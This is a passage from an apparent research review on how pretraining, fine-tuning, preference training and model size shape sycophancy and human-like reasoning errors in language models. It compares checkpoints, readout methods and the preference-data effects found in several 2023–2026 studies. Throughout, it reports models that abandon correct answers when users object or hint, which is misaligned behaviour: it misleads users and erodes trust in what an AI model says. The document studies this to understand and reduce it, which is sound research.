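The apparent effect of model size depends on how the answer is read from the model. Between the 7B and 70B Llama 2 models, accuracy rises by 19.0 points when measured by the first token and by 14.6 points when measured by the written answer, so nearly a quarter of the first-token gain comes from the method of reading the answer.

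Accuracy also doesn't show most of the disagreement. The 7B model's two sets of answers differ on half the questions, but its two accuracies are only six points apart. A bias score could change more than accuracy does, because it also depends on which wrong option the model picks.

Refusals caused much of the mismatch on the survey questions. The 7B Llama 2 model refused up to about half of them, and it refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios. A logit readout still assigns an answer letter to each refused question. That letter might reflect the model's leanings, but it isn't an answer a user would see.

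Stricter instructions reduced the problem for most models but didn't remove it. Adding an example of the answer format often made it worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for the 70B Llama 2 model, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

When Wang and colleagues changed the order of the options, the written answers were also more consistent than the first-token answers in every model except Mixtral. Some of that consistency may come from refusals, since a model that refuses every time is perfectly consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a Mistral model whose first token usually matched what it wrote. For that model, the two methods were about equally robust.

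Some of the difference that *Instructed to Bias* reports between base and fine-tuned models could come from the switch between reading logits and reading written answers.

### Giving both models a fair test

Solved examples in the prompt can show a base model what kind of answer to give, as they did for Mistral on the certainty effect. But the examples can also bias its answers, as the one ending in "C" did. Both models should therefore be given the same examples, with the correct letter varying from one example to the next.

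The prompt's layout can also favor one model. Plain text that ends in "Answer:" resembles an exam paper, a format that appears many times in a base model's training data. A chat model is trained to use a chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Gupta and colleagues gave each base model and its chat version exactly the same characters, so only the weights differed. But the same text doesn't match both models' training equally well, and most of the base models in *Many Biases, One Circuit* did badly in chat format.

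A better design runs both models with and without the chat template. If a difference between them appears in only one format, the format is a likely cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints this way in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* and found that the template neither created nor removed sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues also checked their logit readout, which uses the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position, against the letter each model wrote when allowed to continue. The two matched at least 98.5% of the time for nearly every combination of checkpoint, format and dataset. The exceptions were the Mistral base model, which wrote no letter in up to a tenth of cases on the four-option datasets, and the Qwen2.5 base model on one dataset.

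So the mismatch that Wang and colleagues found isn't inevitable. Yao and colleagues probably avoided it in part because they started the assistant's reply with "Answer:", which makes the model unlikely to begin with "Sure". However, their check confirms only the first letter that a model writes, and a model that reasoned at length before answering might choose a different one.

### Base models that have seen an assistant

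Even a perfect test can mislead if the "base" checkpoint was already trained on assistant data. This may be true of the Qwen2.5 7B base model, because it was the only base model that often followed misleading hints in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

Gupta and colleagues find a possible reason in the Qwen2.5 technical report. Alibaba used earlier Qwen2 chat models to filter and balance the pretraining text, and two of them, one specialized in mathematics, wrote some of it. The base model may therefore have picked up habits from chat models before its own post-training.

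The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The base model switched answers in 5,580 cases and its chat version in about 3,680. If the base model had absorbed some of the effect of post-training, its number of switches should fall between those of an untouched base model and the chat model, not above the chat model's. Later training may have reduced the tendency, or something else in the pretraining text may have caused it. Gupta and colleagues say their comparison can't settle the question.

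Assistant data in pretraining will usually make post-training look less important than it is. Suppose that assistant data would raise a bias score by $E$ in total, and that the base model has already absorbed a fraction $c$ of that effect. If the effects simply add up, the measured difference between the base and chat models is

$$(1-c)\,E$$

With $E = 0.40$ and $c = 0.75$, the difference is only 0.10, so a researcher would conclude that pretraining accounts for most of the bias. This is true in the sense that the model acquired the bias before post-training, but cleaning up ordinary web text wouldn't remove it.

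Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing an earlier checkpoint. Arcee AI released Trinity-Large-TrueBase, a base model saved before the company added any instruction data. Olmo 3's developers put instructions into the midtraining text, so researchers can use a checkpoint from before midtraining. That checkpoint will also be worse at mathematics and code, because midtraining was meant to improve those. Comparing the checkpoints before and after midtraining can therefore show that a behavior changed, but not that the instructions caused the change.

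### Small models that copy large ones

The labels on a size series can hide just as much. Alibaba made its small Qwen3 chat models by distillation, and distillation can also take place during pretraining. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3.2 models partly on the output probabilities of larger Llama 3.1 models, and Google used distillation for Gemma 3. Instead of learning only which word came next in a text, the small model learns to match the probabilities that a large model, the teacher, gave to the possible next words. For each position, it minimizes

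$$-\sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\,\log p_{\text{small}}(y)$$

This sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the teacher gives too much probability to a tempting wrong answer, the small model learns to do so as well.

Suppose that among models trained on ordinary text, a bias appears only in those above 30 billion parameters. A 3B model distilled from a 70B model may show it anyway, and a researcher who compared the two would wrongly conclude that size doesn't matter. A researcher could also wrongly conclude that size does matter, because a small model may copy the larger model's manner more easily than its reasoning. Comparing distilled and undistilled models of the same size would separate the effects of distillation and size, but developers rarely release both.

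Models of different sizes can also differ in how much text they were trained on. Among the models that Hu and Frank tested, Gemma 2B was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Gemma 7B on 6 trillion. The three Llama 2 models were all trained on 2 trillion, which makes them the better series for comparing sizes.

### Tuning every model on the same task

Developers know which benchmarks their models will be tested on, and some train for them. A developer might, for example, add many other multiple-choice questions to the training data before a multiple-choice exam. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It isn't cheating, because the model doesn't see the test questions.

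Practicing a test's task during training can make one model look more capable than another that knows just as much. To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same task data before testing them. A model that had never practiced the task could then catch up with one that had.

Before this adjustment, newer models scored higher on MMLU than older models pretrained with the same amount of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after it, both groups followed the same trend. The apparent progress in pretraining efficiency therefore came largely from practice at the task.

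The adjustment also changed the effect of scale. Researchers say that an ability emerges when it is near chance in small models and then rises sharply in larger ones. MMLU accuracy had seemed to emerge, but after the extra fine-tuning it began to rise at a much smaller scale. Other cases of emergence also largely disappeared. An older explanation is that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for partial progress. But the adjustment also removed jumps that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say the choice of score can't explain.

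*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found a similar shift using checkpoints of 3B, 7B and 13B models. In one of its tasks, CoLA, models judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. After fine-tuning on all the CoLA training data, even the weakest checkpoint in the study was past the point of emergence. With less data, the jump in performance reappeared among stronger models.

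That result complicates the skeptics' case. If fine-tuning taught only the format, a modest amount of data should be enough, and adding more shouldn't keep moving the threshold. The extra examples may also be teaching the ability itself. If so, tuning every model on the same data can erase a real difference in what the models could do beforehand, as well as removing an unfair advantage.

The problem is worse for biases, because fine-tuning on logic questions with correct answers might remove the belief bias the researcher wanted to measure. Teaching the answer format with neutral examples is safer, although in *Many Biases, One Circuit* even ordinary assistant examples brought out a bias.

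### Differences that survive

The skeptics have shown that bad comparisons are easy to make, but better comparisons still find differences. Larger Llama 2 models are more accurate by either method of reading their answers, and the 14.6-point gain in written accuracy is still large. After the adjustment for training on the test task, MMLU accuracy still rises with pretraining computation, but the gap between model generations and much of the sudden jump disappear.

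Some differences between base and chat models also hold up. Yao and colleagues found that chat models abandoned correct answers after a simple objection more often than their base models did, even among answers that the models held equally firmly. An unfamiliar format is also a poor explanation for the difference in yes–no bias between Centaur and Meta's chat model.

A fair comparison should therefore meet these conditions:

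- The base and chat models come from the same lineage, and the researcher has checked whether the base model saw instruction data or text written by chat models.
- The models in a size series had similar amounts of training text, and none of them learned from a larger one.
- Both models see the same solved examples and run in both plain-text and chat formats.
- The researcher scores both models in the same way, checks any logit readout against the written answers, and reports refusals separately.
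- Each bias score comes with the model's accuracy on the neutral prompts, so that readers can tell an unbiased model from one that is guessing.
- If one model has had more practice at the task, the researcher also reports results after tuning both on the same neutral examples.

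## Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with or deferring to a user because of what the user said rather than the evidence. Researchers have traced it to pretraining, SFT, preference training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Their findings differ because they measured different behaviors, which have partly different origins. Some measured agreement with opinions, some measured the effect of a hint in the prompt, and others measured what a model does when a user objects to its answer.

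### The early dispute

The argument about where sycophancy comes from began with questions of opinion in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Perez and colleagues gave models a user's description of their background and beliefs, followed by a question about politics, philosophy or language research on which people disagree. They varied model size and the number of RLHF steps. Larger models agreed with the user more often, even without RLHF, and RLHF neither increased nor reduced this tendency. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), by Jerry Wei and colleagues, found that Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion or more parameters also agreed with users. The tendency grew with size, and instruction tuning increased it further.

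Both results suggested that sycophancy comes from pretraining and model size. But in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023), the blogger nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's base models on the same questions about language research. The base models showed little or no tendency to agree with the user, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly did.

One possible explanation is that the models with zero RLHF steps in the first study weren't pure base models. Before any RLHF, Anthropic may have given them the training that made its larger models more truthful, which would have taught them something about being an assistant. This wouldn't explain the PaLM results, though.

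*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three newer open base models on questions from the 2022 test. The models sided with the user 71.4%, 71.6% and 72.1% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. So at least some base models lean toward the user's opinion, though it is less clear that they are deferring to anyone. A base model continues a text, and a conservative answer is likely to follow a committed conservative's description of himself, whoever is supposed to be answering.

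The case for preference training as the source of sycophancy rested mainly on what raters reward. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that whether a response matches the user's views is among the best predictors of which response people prefer. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give the responses that raters favor. This explanation is plausible, but it still has to be tested by comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training.

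### Gap, push and flip

Most later studies use factual questions, where agreeing with the user can be plainly wrong. They usually report how often a model abandons a correct answer after someone suggests a wrong one. Yao and colleagues point out that this rate depends on both how far the suggestion moves the model and how strongly the model favored its original answer.

To separate them, they give the model a multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Let $\hat{a}$ be the model's answer to the question on its own and $x$ the option that the sentence names. If $p_0$ stands for the model's probabilities without the sentence and $p_s$ for its probabilities with it, then

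$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat{a}) - \log p_0(x)$$

$$\text{gap}_s = \log p_s(\hat{a}) - \log p_s(x)$$

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s$$

The first gap is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The model flips when the suggested option becomes its top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the first gap. Gaps and pushes are measured in logits, the units of log-odds, so each logit multiplies the odds by 2.72.

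Suppose a base model favors the correct answer by 1.5 logits and its chat version favors it by 6. The same suggestion pushes the base model by 2 logits and the chat model by 4. If only two options are in play, this happens:

| | Gap before | Push | Gap after | Probability of correct answer | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5 | 2 | -0.5 | 82% → 38% | Yes |
| Chat model | 6 | 4 | 2 | 99.8% → 88% | No |

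The suggestion has twice as much effect on the chat model, but a count of changed answers would make the chat model look less sycophantic because its original answer has a larger lead. That lead isn't always an advantage, because it would also make the model less likely to change a wrong answer when the user is right.

Yao and colleagues measured gap, push and flip at 13 checkpoints from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and 40 ways of naming an option, which varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it. They measured sycophancy on questions that the model answered correctly on its own, using suggestions that named a wrong answer. They sorted each model's questions into fifths by firmness to compare models at a similar gap.

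The real models resembled the invented ones. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's top answer two to twenty times larger, depending on the lineage and the questions, while accuracy on MMLU changed by only a few points. The push from "I think the answer is X" varied much less between loosely and firmly held answers than the lead did. As a result, post-trained models flipped less often than their base models, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as hard.

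### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Yao and colleagues then ranked the suggestions by how far each one pushed a model, and used ten comparisons to check whether post-training changed the ranking. For example, they compared a professor's statement with a bare mention of the option, and a user who insists with one who hedges. In 196 of 200 cases, across five lineages and four datasets, the same suggestion had the larger effect on both the base model and its released descendant. A professor who "said" the answer was B generally moved both models more than one who "insisted" on it, a pattern that developers are unlikely to have trained deliberately.

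This is strong evidence that the ranking of sources comes from pretraining, but the base models' deference was weak. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which answer is correct, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, a stranger described as wrong almost every time had about the same effect as this mention, and the professor or the user added only about one logit. Much of what looks like deference in a base model may therefore be a tendency to repeat a letter it has just read.

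Post-training changed the effects of the professor and the user in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, where both ended up two to four logits above the bare mention. In the Llama 3.1 models, both stayed near their base-model levels. In every lineage, post-training also slightly reduced the weight given to the unreliable stranger.

The chat template doesn't explain these results. Using the chat versions' templates with the base models changed no suggestion's average push by more than 1.3 logits. Some details do depend on the template, which changed the ranking in Qwen2.5's base model and made the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral considerably firmer.

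Larger models did not resist suggestions better in this test either. Yao and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1 at 70B and Qwen2.5 at 14B, 32B and 72B on MMLU. The push from a suggestion did not shrink with size, and the base models' typical lead stayed between 2 and 5 logits at every size from 7B to 72B. In plain text, the 70B Llama base model had a lead of 3.5 logits, compared with 5.0 for the 8B chat model.

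Size did affect whose opinion the models followed. The user's opinion had about half a logit more influence than the professor's in the smallest Qwen2.5 base model and about half a logit less in the largest. Since this change appeared in base models, it must have come from pretraining at a larger scale.

### Giving way to an objection

Yao and colleagues also followed the model's answer with a second message, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no alternative. They left out the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter at this point. The other three base models mostly kept their answers. They abandoned almost none of their correct answers in the firmest fifth, and at most 20% in each of the others, except the two least firm fifths in Qwen2.5.

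The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. They still differed from the base models when answers of equal firmness were compared, which is strong evidence that post-training adds to sycophancy. Post-trained models also give firmer answers, which should have made them less likely to change those answers.

Preference training can't be the only cause, because sycophancy was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, it was most frequent at the SFT checkpoint, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, it increased from SFT to DPO and again in the final model.

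Naming an alternative answer had a much larger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is X" after the model had answered, post-trained models switched answers on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence came before the question, they switched on only 12% to 52%. Most of them often switched even when their original answer was firm. OLMo 2's post-trained checkpoints switched on all of their firmest answers, while Qwen2.5's chat model switched on about a quarter of its firmest answers.

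Base models sometimes gave way in conversation too. When the user named an alternative, the Llama 3.1 base model changed about half of its correct answers, regardless of how confident it had been in them. Yao and colleagues also cite *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), in which Genadi and colleagues found that other base models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, abandoned their answers about half the time after the bare objection. So post-training makes giving way to an objection much more common in the lineages that Yao and colleagues tested, but some base models already give way often.

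### Whether the mechanism exists before post-training

A base model can already have the mechanism for a behavior it rarely shows. The two papers by Gupta and colleagues on hints toward a wrong option disagree about this. These hints, or cues, include a user's suggestion, a false earlier answer attributed to the model, and an irrelevant fact.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* reports that the Llama 3.1 base model switched to the cued answer 11 times over the whole test, while its chat version switched about 5,950 times. For Gemma 2, the counts were 62 and about 5,220. In OLMo 2, the share of known answers that switched rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, by far the largest change between stages.

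Gupta and colleagues also checked whether base models represent a cue internally without acting on it. They tried to use the base model's activations to distinguish prompts on which the chat model had followed the cue from prompts on which it had not. This worked fairly well for explicit suggestions, with a score of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. The same method scored 0.54 on the questions without the suggestion, so question difficulty explains little of the result. For the other cues, the base models' activations carried almost no extra information.

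In the second paper, *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues looked for the components responsible, focusing on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the position where the model is about to answer. For each model, they found the eight heads that mattered most and replaced their outputs with those from the same question without the cue. In three chat models, this reversed 69% to 92% of the flips, pooled over four kinds of cue, while replacing random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

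Researchers copied the base model's weights for choosing what to attend to, and for passing the result on, into these heads in the chat model. If post-training had built cue-following into the heads, this should have reduced it, but the chat model's rate of giving way barely changed. Post-training could instead have altered other parts of the chat model that supply the heads' input. The test does show that the difference between base and chat models doesn't lie in these particular weights.

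The two papers conflict largely because most base models do badly in chat format. When both versions of a model got plain-text prompts, post-training significantly lowered the rate of giving way in four of six models. In OLMo 2 the rate rose from 33% to 43%, but the increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored generated text instead of logits.

The behavior can also appear without the 200 assistant examples that brought it out in chat format. Gupta and colleagues tested the Llama 3.1 base model on questions chosen because a chat model gave way on them. Placing eight turns of unrelated dialogue before the question raised the base model's rate of giving way from 22% to 69%. Prompts don't change a model's weights, so the base model must already have been able to follow cues in this way.

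Later training still changed how strongly the models responded to the cue. Between DPO and the final reinforcement-learning checkpoint, the cue's effect on the probability of the wrong answer grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of those increases were statistically significant. In Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two checkpoints. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved its effect in each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to its size in the other. So reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can make a model more responsive to hints toward wrong ones, apparently by changing what it attends to.

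The evidence on cues in the prompt better supports the second paper's view that the mechanism comes from pretraining and that post-training determines when and how strongly the model uses it. The evidence on objections is weaker. Replacing the outputs of the same heads reversed 75% of the cases in which a small Gemma 2 chat model abandoned its answer, and 44% of those in the Llama 3.1 chat model, so giving way to an objection partly uses the same mechanism.

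The format problem could also affect Yao and colleagues' objection test, since their base models had to answer in chat templates. The problem probably matters less there, because the template changed most base models' leads by less than half a logit in the single-question tests. But a base model with a stable lead on the first question might still fail to treat the second message as an objection from someone it is talking to.

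### What size changes

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) separate firmness from pressure in almost the same way. Their "truth margin" is how far the model favors the correct answer over the wrong one before any pressure, and "manipulation sensitivity" is how far pressure shifts that margin. They tested 56 models from six families, with 0.3B to 32B parameters, on questions with one correct and one plausible wrong answer. They kept only facts that the model could produce without seeing the options and favored when it saw them.

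On average across the models, they flipped their answers in 55% of cases when an expert endorsed the wrong answer, 47% when the user was very sure of it, and 17% when the user was very unsure. Telling the model that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer, had almost no effect.

Across 23 pairs of base and chat models, post-training lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. The median lead of the correct answer grew by 10.75 logits, while pressure moved the chat models about 2.7 logits more than the base models. The chat models flipped less often because their larger lead outweighed the larger shift. This matches the pattern Yao and colleagues found for claims in the prompt.

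A model's typical lead doesn't fully determine how often its answers flip, because only answers near the boundary can flip. When the prompt offered a bribe for the wrong answer, chat models had the same 10.75-logit advantage over base models in their typical lead, but the flip rates were nearly the same. Post-training prevented 327 of the base models' flips but introduced 301 new ones.

The average of 23 pairs also obscures an interaction between size and post-training, because the effect of post-training reversed in some small models. De Marez and colleagues compared each model's flip rate under whichever kind of pressure worked best on it. The chat model flipped less often in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3 14B. When post-training made a model below 7B worse, its flip rate rose by a median of 42 percentage points, while the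 median improvement was 9 points.

De Marez and colleagues found that larger chat models flipped less, even among answers of similar relative firmness. Among base models, flip rates showed no clear trend with size. Larger base models favored the truth more firmly, but some of their answers also became easier to shift. Yao and colleagues found that firmness stayed flat from 7B up, which is broadly compatible with the increase in firmness here, because much of it could occur below that size.

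The study has two weaknesses as evidence about size. Its 28,704 paired observations come from only 87 distinct questions. And some of the small models, including those in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, learned partly from larger models, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of the number of parameters.

It is also unclear whether making a model more confident would protect it from sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues tried this by steering models along a direction associated with confidence. As confidence rose, the models tended to give way less in seven of the 13 settings and more in the other six. One possible reason is that an intervention that widens the gap can also strengthen the push.

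### Scores after each stage

The studies of hints and objections mostly use multiple choice. Yang and colleagues took a broader view with three benchmarks, which they ran on SmolLM3, a 3B open model, as well as OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The first, SycEval, measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after a rebuttal. The second is the 2022 test of agreement with opinions. The third, ELEPHANT, scores personal advice for things like validating the user's feelings too readily or accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

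| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
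| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training isn't the main cause of sycophancy. They point out that the SFT checkpoints score at least 92% of what the models score after preference training, and at least 85% of the final score.

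Those percentages understate the importance of the later stages because they include what the base model already did. In OLMo 3, agreement with opinions rose by 21.9 points between the base and the final model. SFT contributed 8.0 of those points, preference training 2.2 and RLVR 11.7. RLVR therefore contributed the most, even though it is supposed to reward only answers a program can check. In Tülu 3, where the total rise was almost the same, SFT contributed 12.7 points, preference training 7.2 and RLVR 1.5. The advice scores fit the conclusion much better, since SFT produced nearly all of the rise in every model.

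The rebuttal scores moved the other way. In all three families, rates were highest in the base models and lower after SFT. But in SmolLM3, the rate had already fallen to 24.5% after midtraining, and SFT then more than doubled it. A researcher with only the base and SFT checkpoints would wrongly credit SFT with the reduction.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They extracted a direction for sycophancy in each final model, much like a persona vector, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data had broadly similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were also SFT datasets.

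This is weak evidence against preference training as the source of sycophancy, because preference training learns from the difference between two responses. In all three families, the preferred responses activated the direction more than the rejected ones. The direction also had little effect on sycophancy in OLMo 3, where adding it to the activations raised judged sycophancy by less than one point out of 100.

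Preference training may also contribute to sycophancy indirectly, even if these open models learn it during SFT. Developers used stronger chat models to write a sizable part of the SFT data, and those models had gone through preference training. A model that imitates their replies could pick up habits that human raters once rewarded. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect this influence because the stronger models' training recipes aren't public.

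### Who writes the preferred responses

Preference training had a much larger effect in another test of the same OLMo 3 model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After the model answered, they raised one of 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook gives a different answer. OLMo 3 abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO. RLVR left the rate about the same. In Tülu 3, DPO slightly lowered the rate.

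Blank and colleagues traced the difference to how the developers made the preference data. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, a strong model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every preferred response, and a weak one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected response. In this method, called delta learning, the trained model is meant to learn from the difference in quality. But the stronger model also gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the weaker one. For Tülu 3, by contrast, a GPT model judged responses from a varied pool of models.

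If one model $C$ writes all the preferred responses and another model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the choices is

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that each model gives to a response $y$. DPO therefore rewards whatever $C$ does more often than $R$, whether or not it makes the response better. A kind of reply that $C$ gives 22.5 times as often earns a bonus of $\log 22.5$, or about 3.1, over one that both give equally often.

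To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 student models on responses from different pairs of models. The log-ratio of the sycophancy rates of the two models in each pair accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. When they reversed the labels on the Qwen3 pairs, so that the student was trained to prefer the weak model's responses, its rate fell from 35% to 0.6%. They then returned to Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and prompts and had the two Qwen3 models write new responses. DPO on these pairs more than doubled the sycophancy rate.

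These experiments are the best causal evidence on the preference stage, because they change the data but keep the starting checkpoint fixed. They also show that the effect doesn't require raters who like agreement. Only 4% of OLMo 3's preference examples had more than one turn, and 11 of about 260,000 contained a factual correction from the user. An automated judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred only about a tenth of the time.

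The formula doesn't explain how a student learns to give way to objections from data that contains almost none. The student has to generalize from ordinary replies, perhaps by becoming more like the strong model in many respects. More capable writer models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the log-ratio may partly measure a gap in ability. The signal is spread across many pairs. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible did not reduce sycophancy, and a random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect. SFT on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that the contrast with the weak model matters.

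The results on size differ from those of De Marez and colleagues, who found that larger chat models were more robust, but the two studies tested different kinds of pressure. De Marez and colleagues put the wrong answer in the prompt, whereas Blank and colleagues objected after the model had answered. A larger chat model can be better at resisting a wrong answer in the prompt and still give in more easily to a later objection. A 0.6B model may also keep its answer because it hardly takes in the objection.

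The papers' results on whether preference training raises or lowers sycophancy agree more closely than their conclusions do. Yao et al., Yang et al. and Blank et al. all found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give way to an objection or rebuttal. Both studies that tested OLMo 3 found that DPO made it more likely to give way, though by 3 points in one and 20 in the other. The claim that preference training causes sycophancy is therefore too general, because the effect depends on which responses the developer pairs.

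### Why studies disagree about base models

The largest remaining conflict is about how often base models give up correct answers in conversation. They gave up 59% to 78% of them in Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test, but mostly less than 20% in Yao and colleagues' test.

The two tests applied very different pressure. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write rebuttals at four levels: a simple disagreement, an appeal to authority, a justification and a citation. A base model that treats text in its context as evidence should move further toward a wrong answer when that text contains an argument and a reference. A bare "I don't think that's right" contains no evidence for another answer. On this explanation, both results are correct because base models are susceptible to arguments but not to disapproval.

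The scoring differed too. Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters. Yang and colleagues had another model judge free text, where a base model can make many errors that are unrelated to the user. If a base model solves each mathematics problem 60% of the time and starts from scratch after each message, it will get 40% of the problems it first solved wrong on the second attempt, and the judge will record every one as giving in to the user. Yang and colleagues filtered out incoherent replies, but a fluent wrong calculation would pass the filter. Such errors would also help explain why the rate fell after SFT, if SFT made the models' calculations more consistent.

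The absolute rates clearly depend heavily on the test. After SFT, OLMo 3 7B gave up 60.5% of its correct answers in response to the escalating rebuttals but only 12% in response to the short objections that Blank and colleagues used. Genadi and colleagues' result is harder to explain by the strength of the argument, because their small base models yielded to a bare challenge about half the time. The models' size, the format or the scoring could be responsible.

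A single experiment could separate these explanations. It would take every checkpoint of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, including the base models, and put the same questions to all of them. After a correct answer, the user would send one of four replies:

- a neutral request for a final answer
- a bare objection
- a wrong alternative without a reason
- the same alternative with an argument and a citation

The researchers would run each conversation both as a plain transcript and in the chat template. They would score the answer letters and the free text from the same runs, and compare checkpoints at equal gaps.

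The neutral request is the most important control. If base models change their answers about as often after a neutral request as after an objection, they are inconsistent rather than sycophantic, and the high rates in free text are mostly noise. If they change their answers only when given an argument, they are responding to what looks like evidence. If they change their answers after a bare objection in a plain transcript but not in the chat template, the tendency was already present from pretraining and the template masked it.

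## Whether human-like errors vanish after post-training

People make many mistakes that, unlike sycophancy, don't involve agreeing with someone. In 2023, the newest chat models seemed to have stopped making some of these. Later studies tested whether models can predict what people actually choose, including their mistakes. On this measure, post-training usually makes models slightly less human-like, though not on every task.

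### Trick questions from GPT-1 to GPT-4

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave ten OpenAI models 150 questions modeled on the cognitive reflection test. Psychologists use this test to see whether people check an answer that comes quickly to mind. The question about the price of a chair and a coat is of this type.

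In another question, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. How long does it take to fill half the cave? The answer is 59 days, because the colony doubles on the last day. The tempting answer is 30 days, but at that point the colony still has 30 doublings to go, and $2^{30}$ is about 1.07 billion, so the cave is less than a billionth full.

The researchers used new versions of the questions because the models had probably seen the famous ones, with their solutions, in training. They also put the questions to 455 people. These are the results for four of the models:

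| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smaller models mostly failed to understand the questions, and nearly all of curie's correct answers came from repeating a number in the prompt. As the models became more capable, they gave the tempting wrong answer more often, until ChatGPT reversed the trend. Hu and Frank's results suggest that the rise doesn't require post-training, since large base models also gave the tempting answer a much higher probability than the correct one.

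Hagendorff and colleagues found the same pattern with 50 semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a false assumption. A well-known example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Noah, not Moses, built the Ark. Davinci-003 missed the false assumption 72% of the time, compared with 64% for people. When a model gave the tempting answer, the researchers asked a second question to check that it could state the relevant fact, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain these errors. Correct answers rose from 18% in davinci-003 to 74% in ChatGPT-3.5 and 88% in ChatGPT-4.

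### Why the errors fell

These results can't show what caused the fall in human-like errors. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI changed the training data and the chat tuning, and the new models began to write out their reasoning. ChatGPT-4 may also have been larger, but OpenAI published few details.

The most useful comparison is between davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5. OpenAI says it fine-tuned davinci-003 to make ChatGPT-3.5, so the two models are probably about the same size. But davinci-003 had already been through RLHF, so the drop in errors occurred between two post-trained models and must have come from something more specific than post-training in general.

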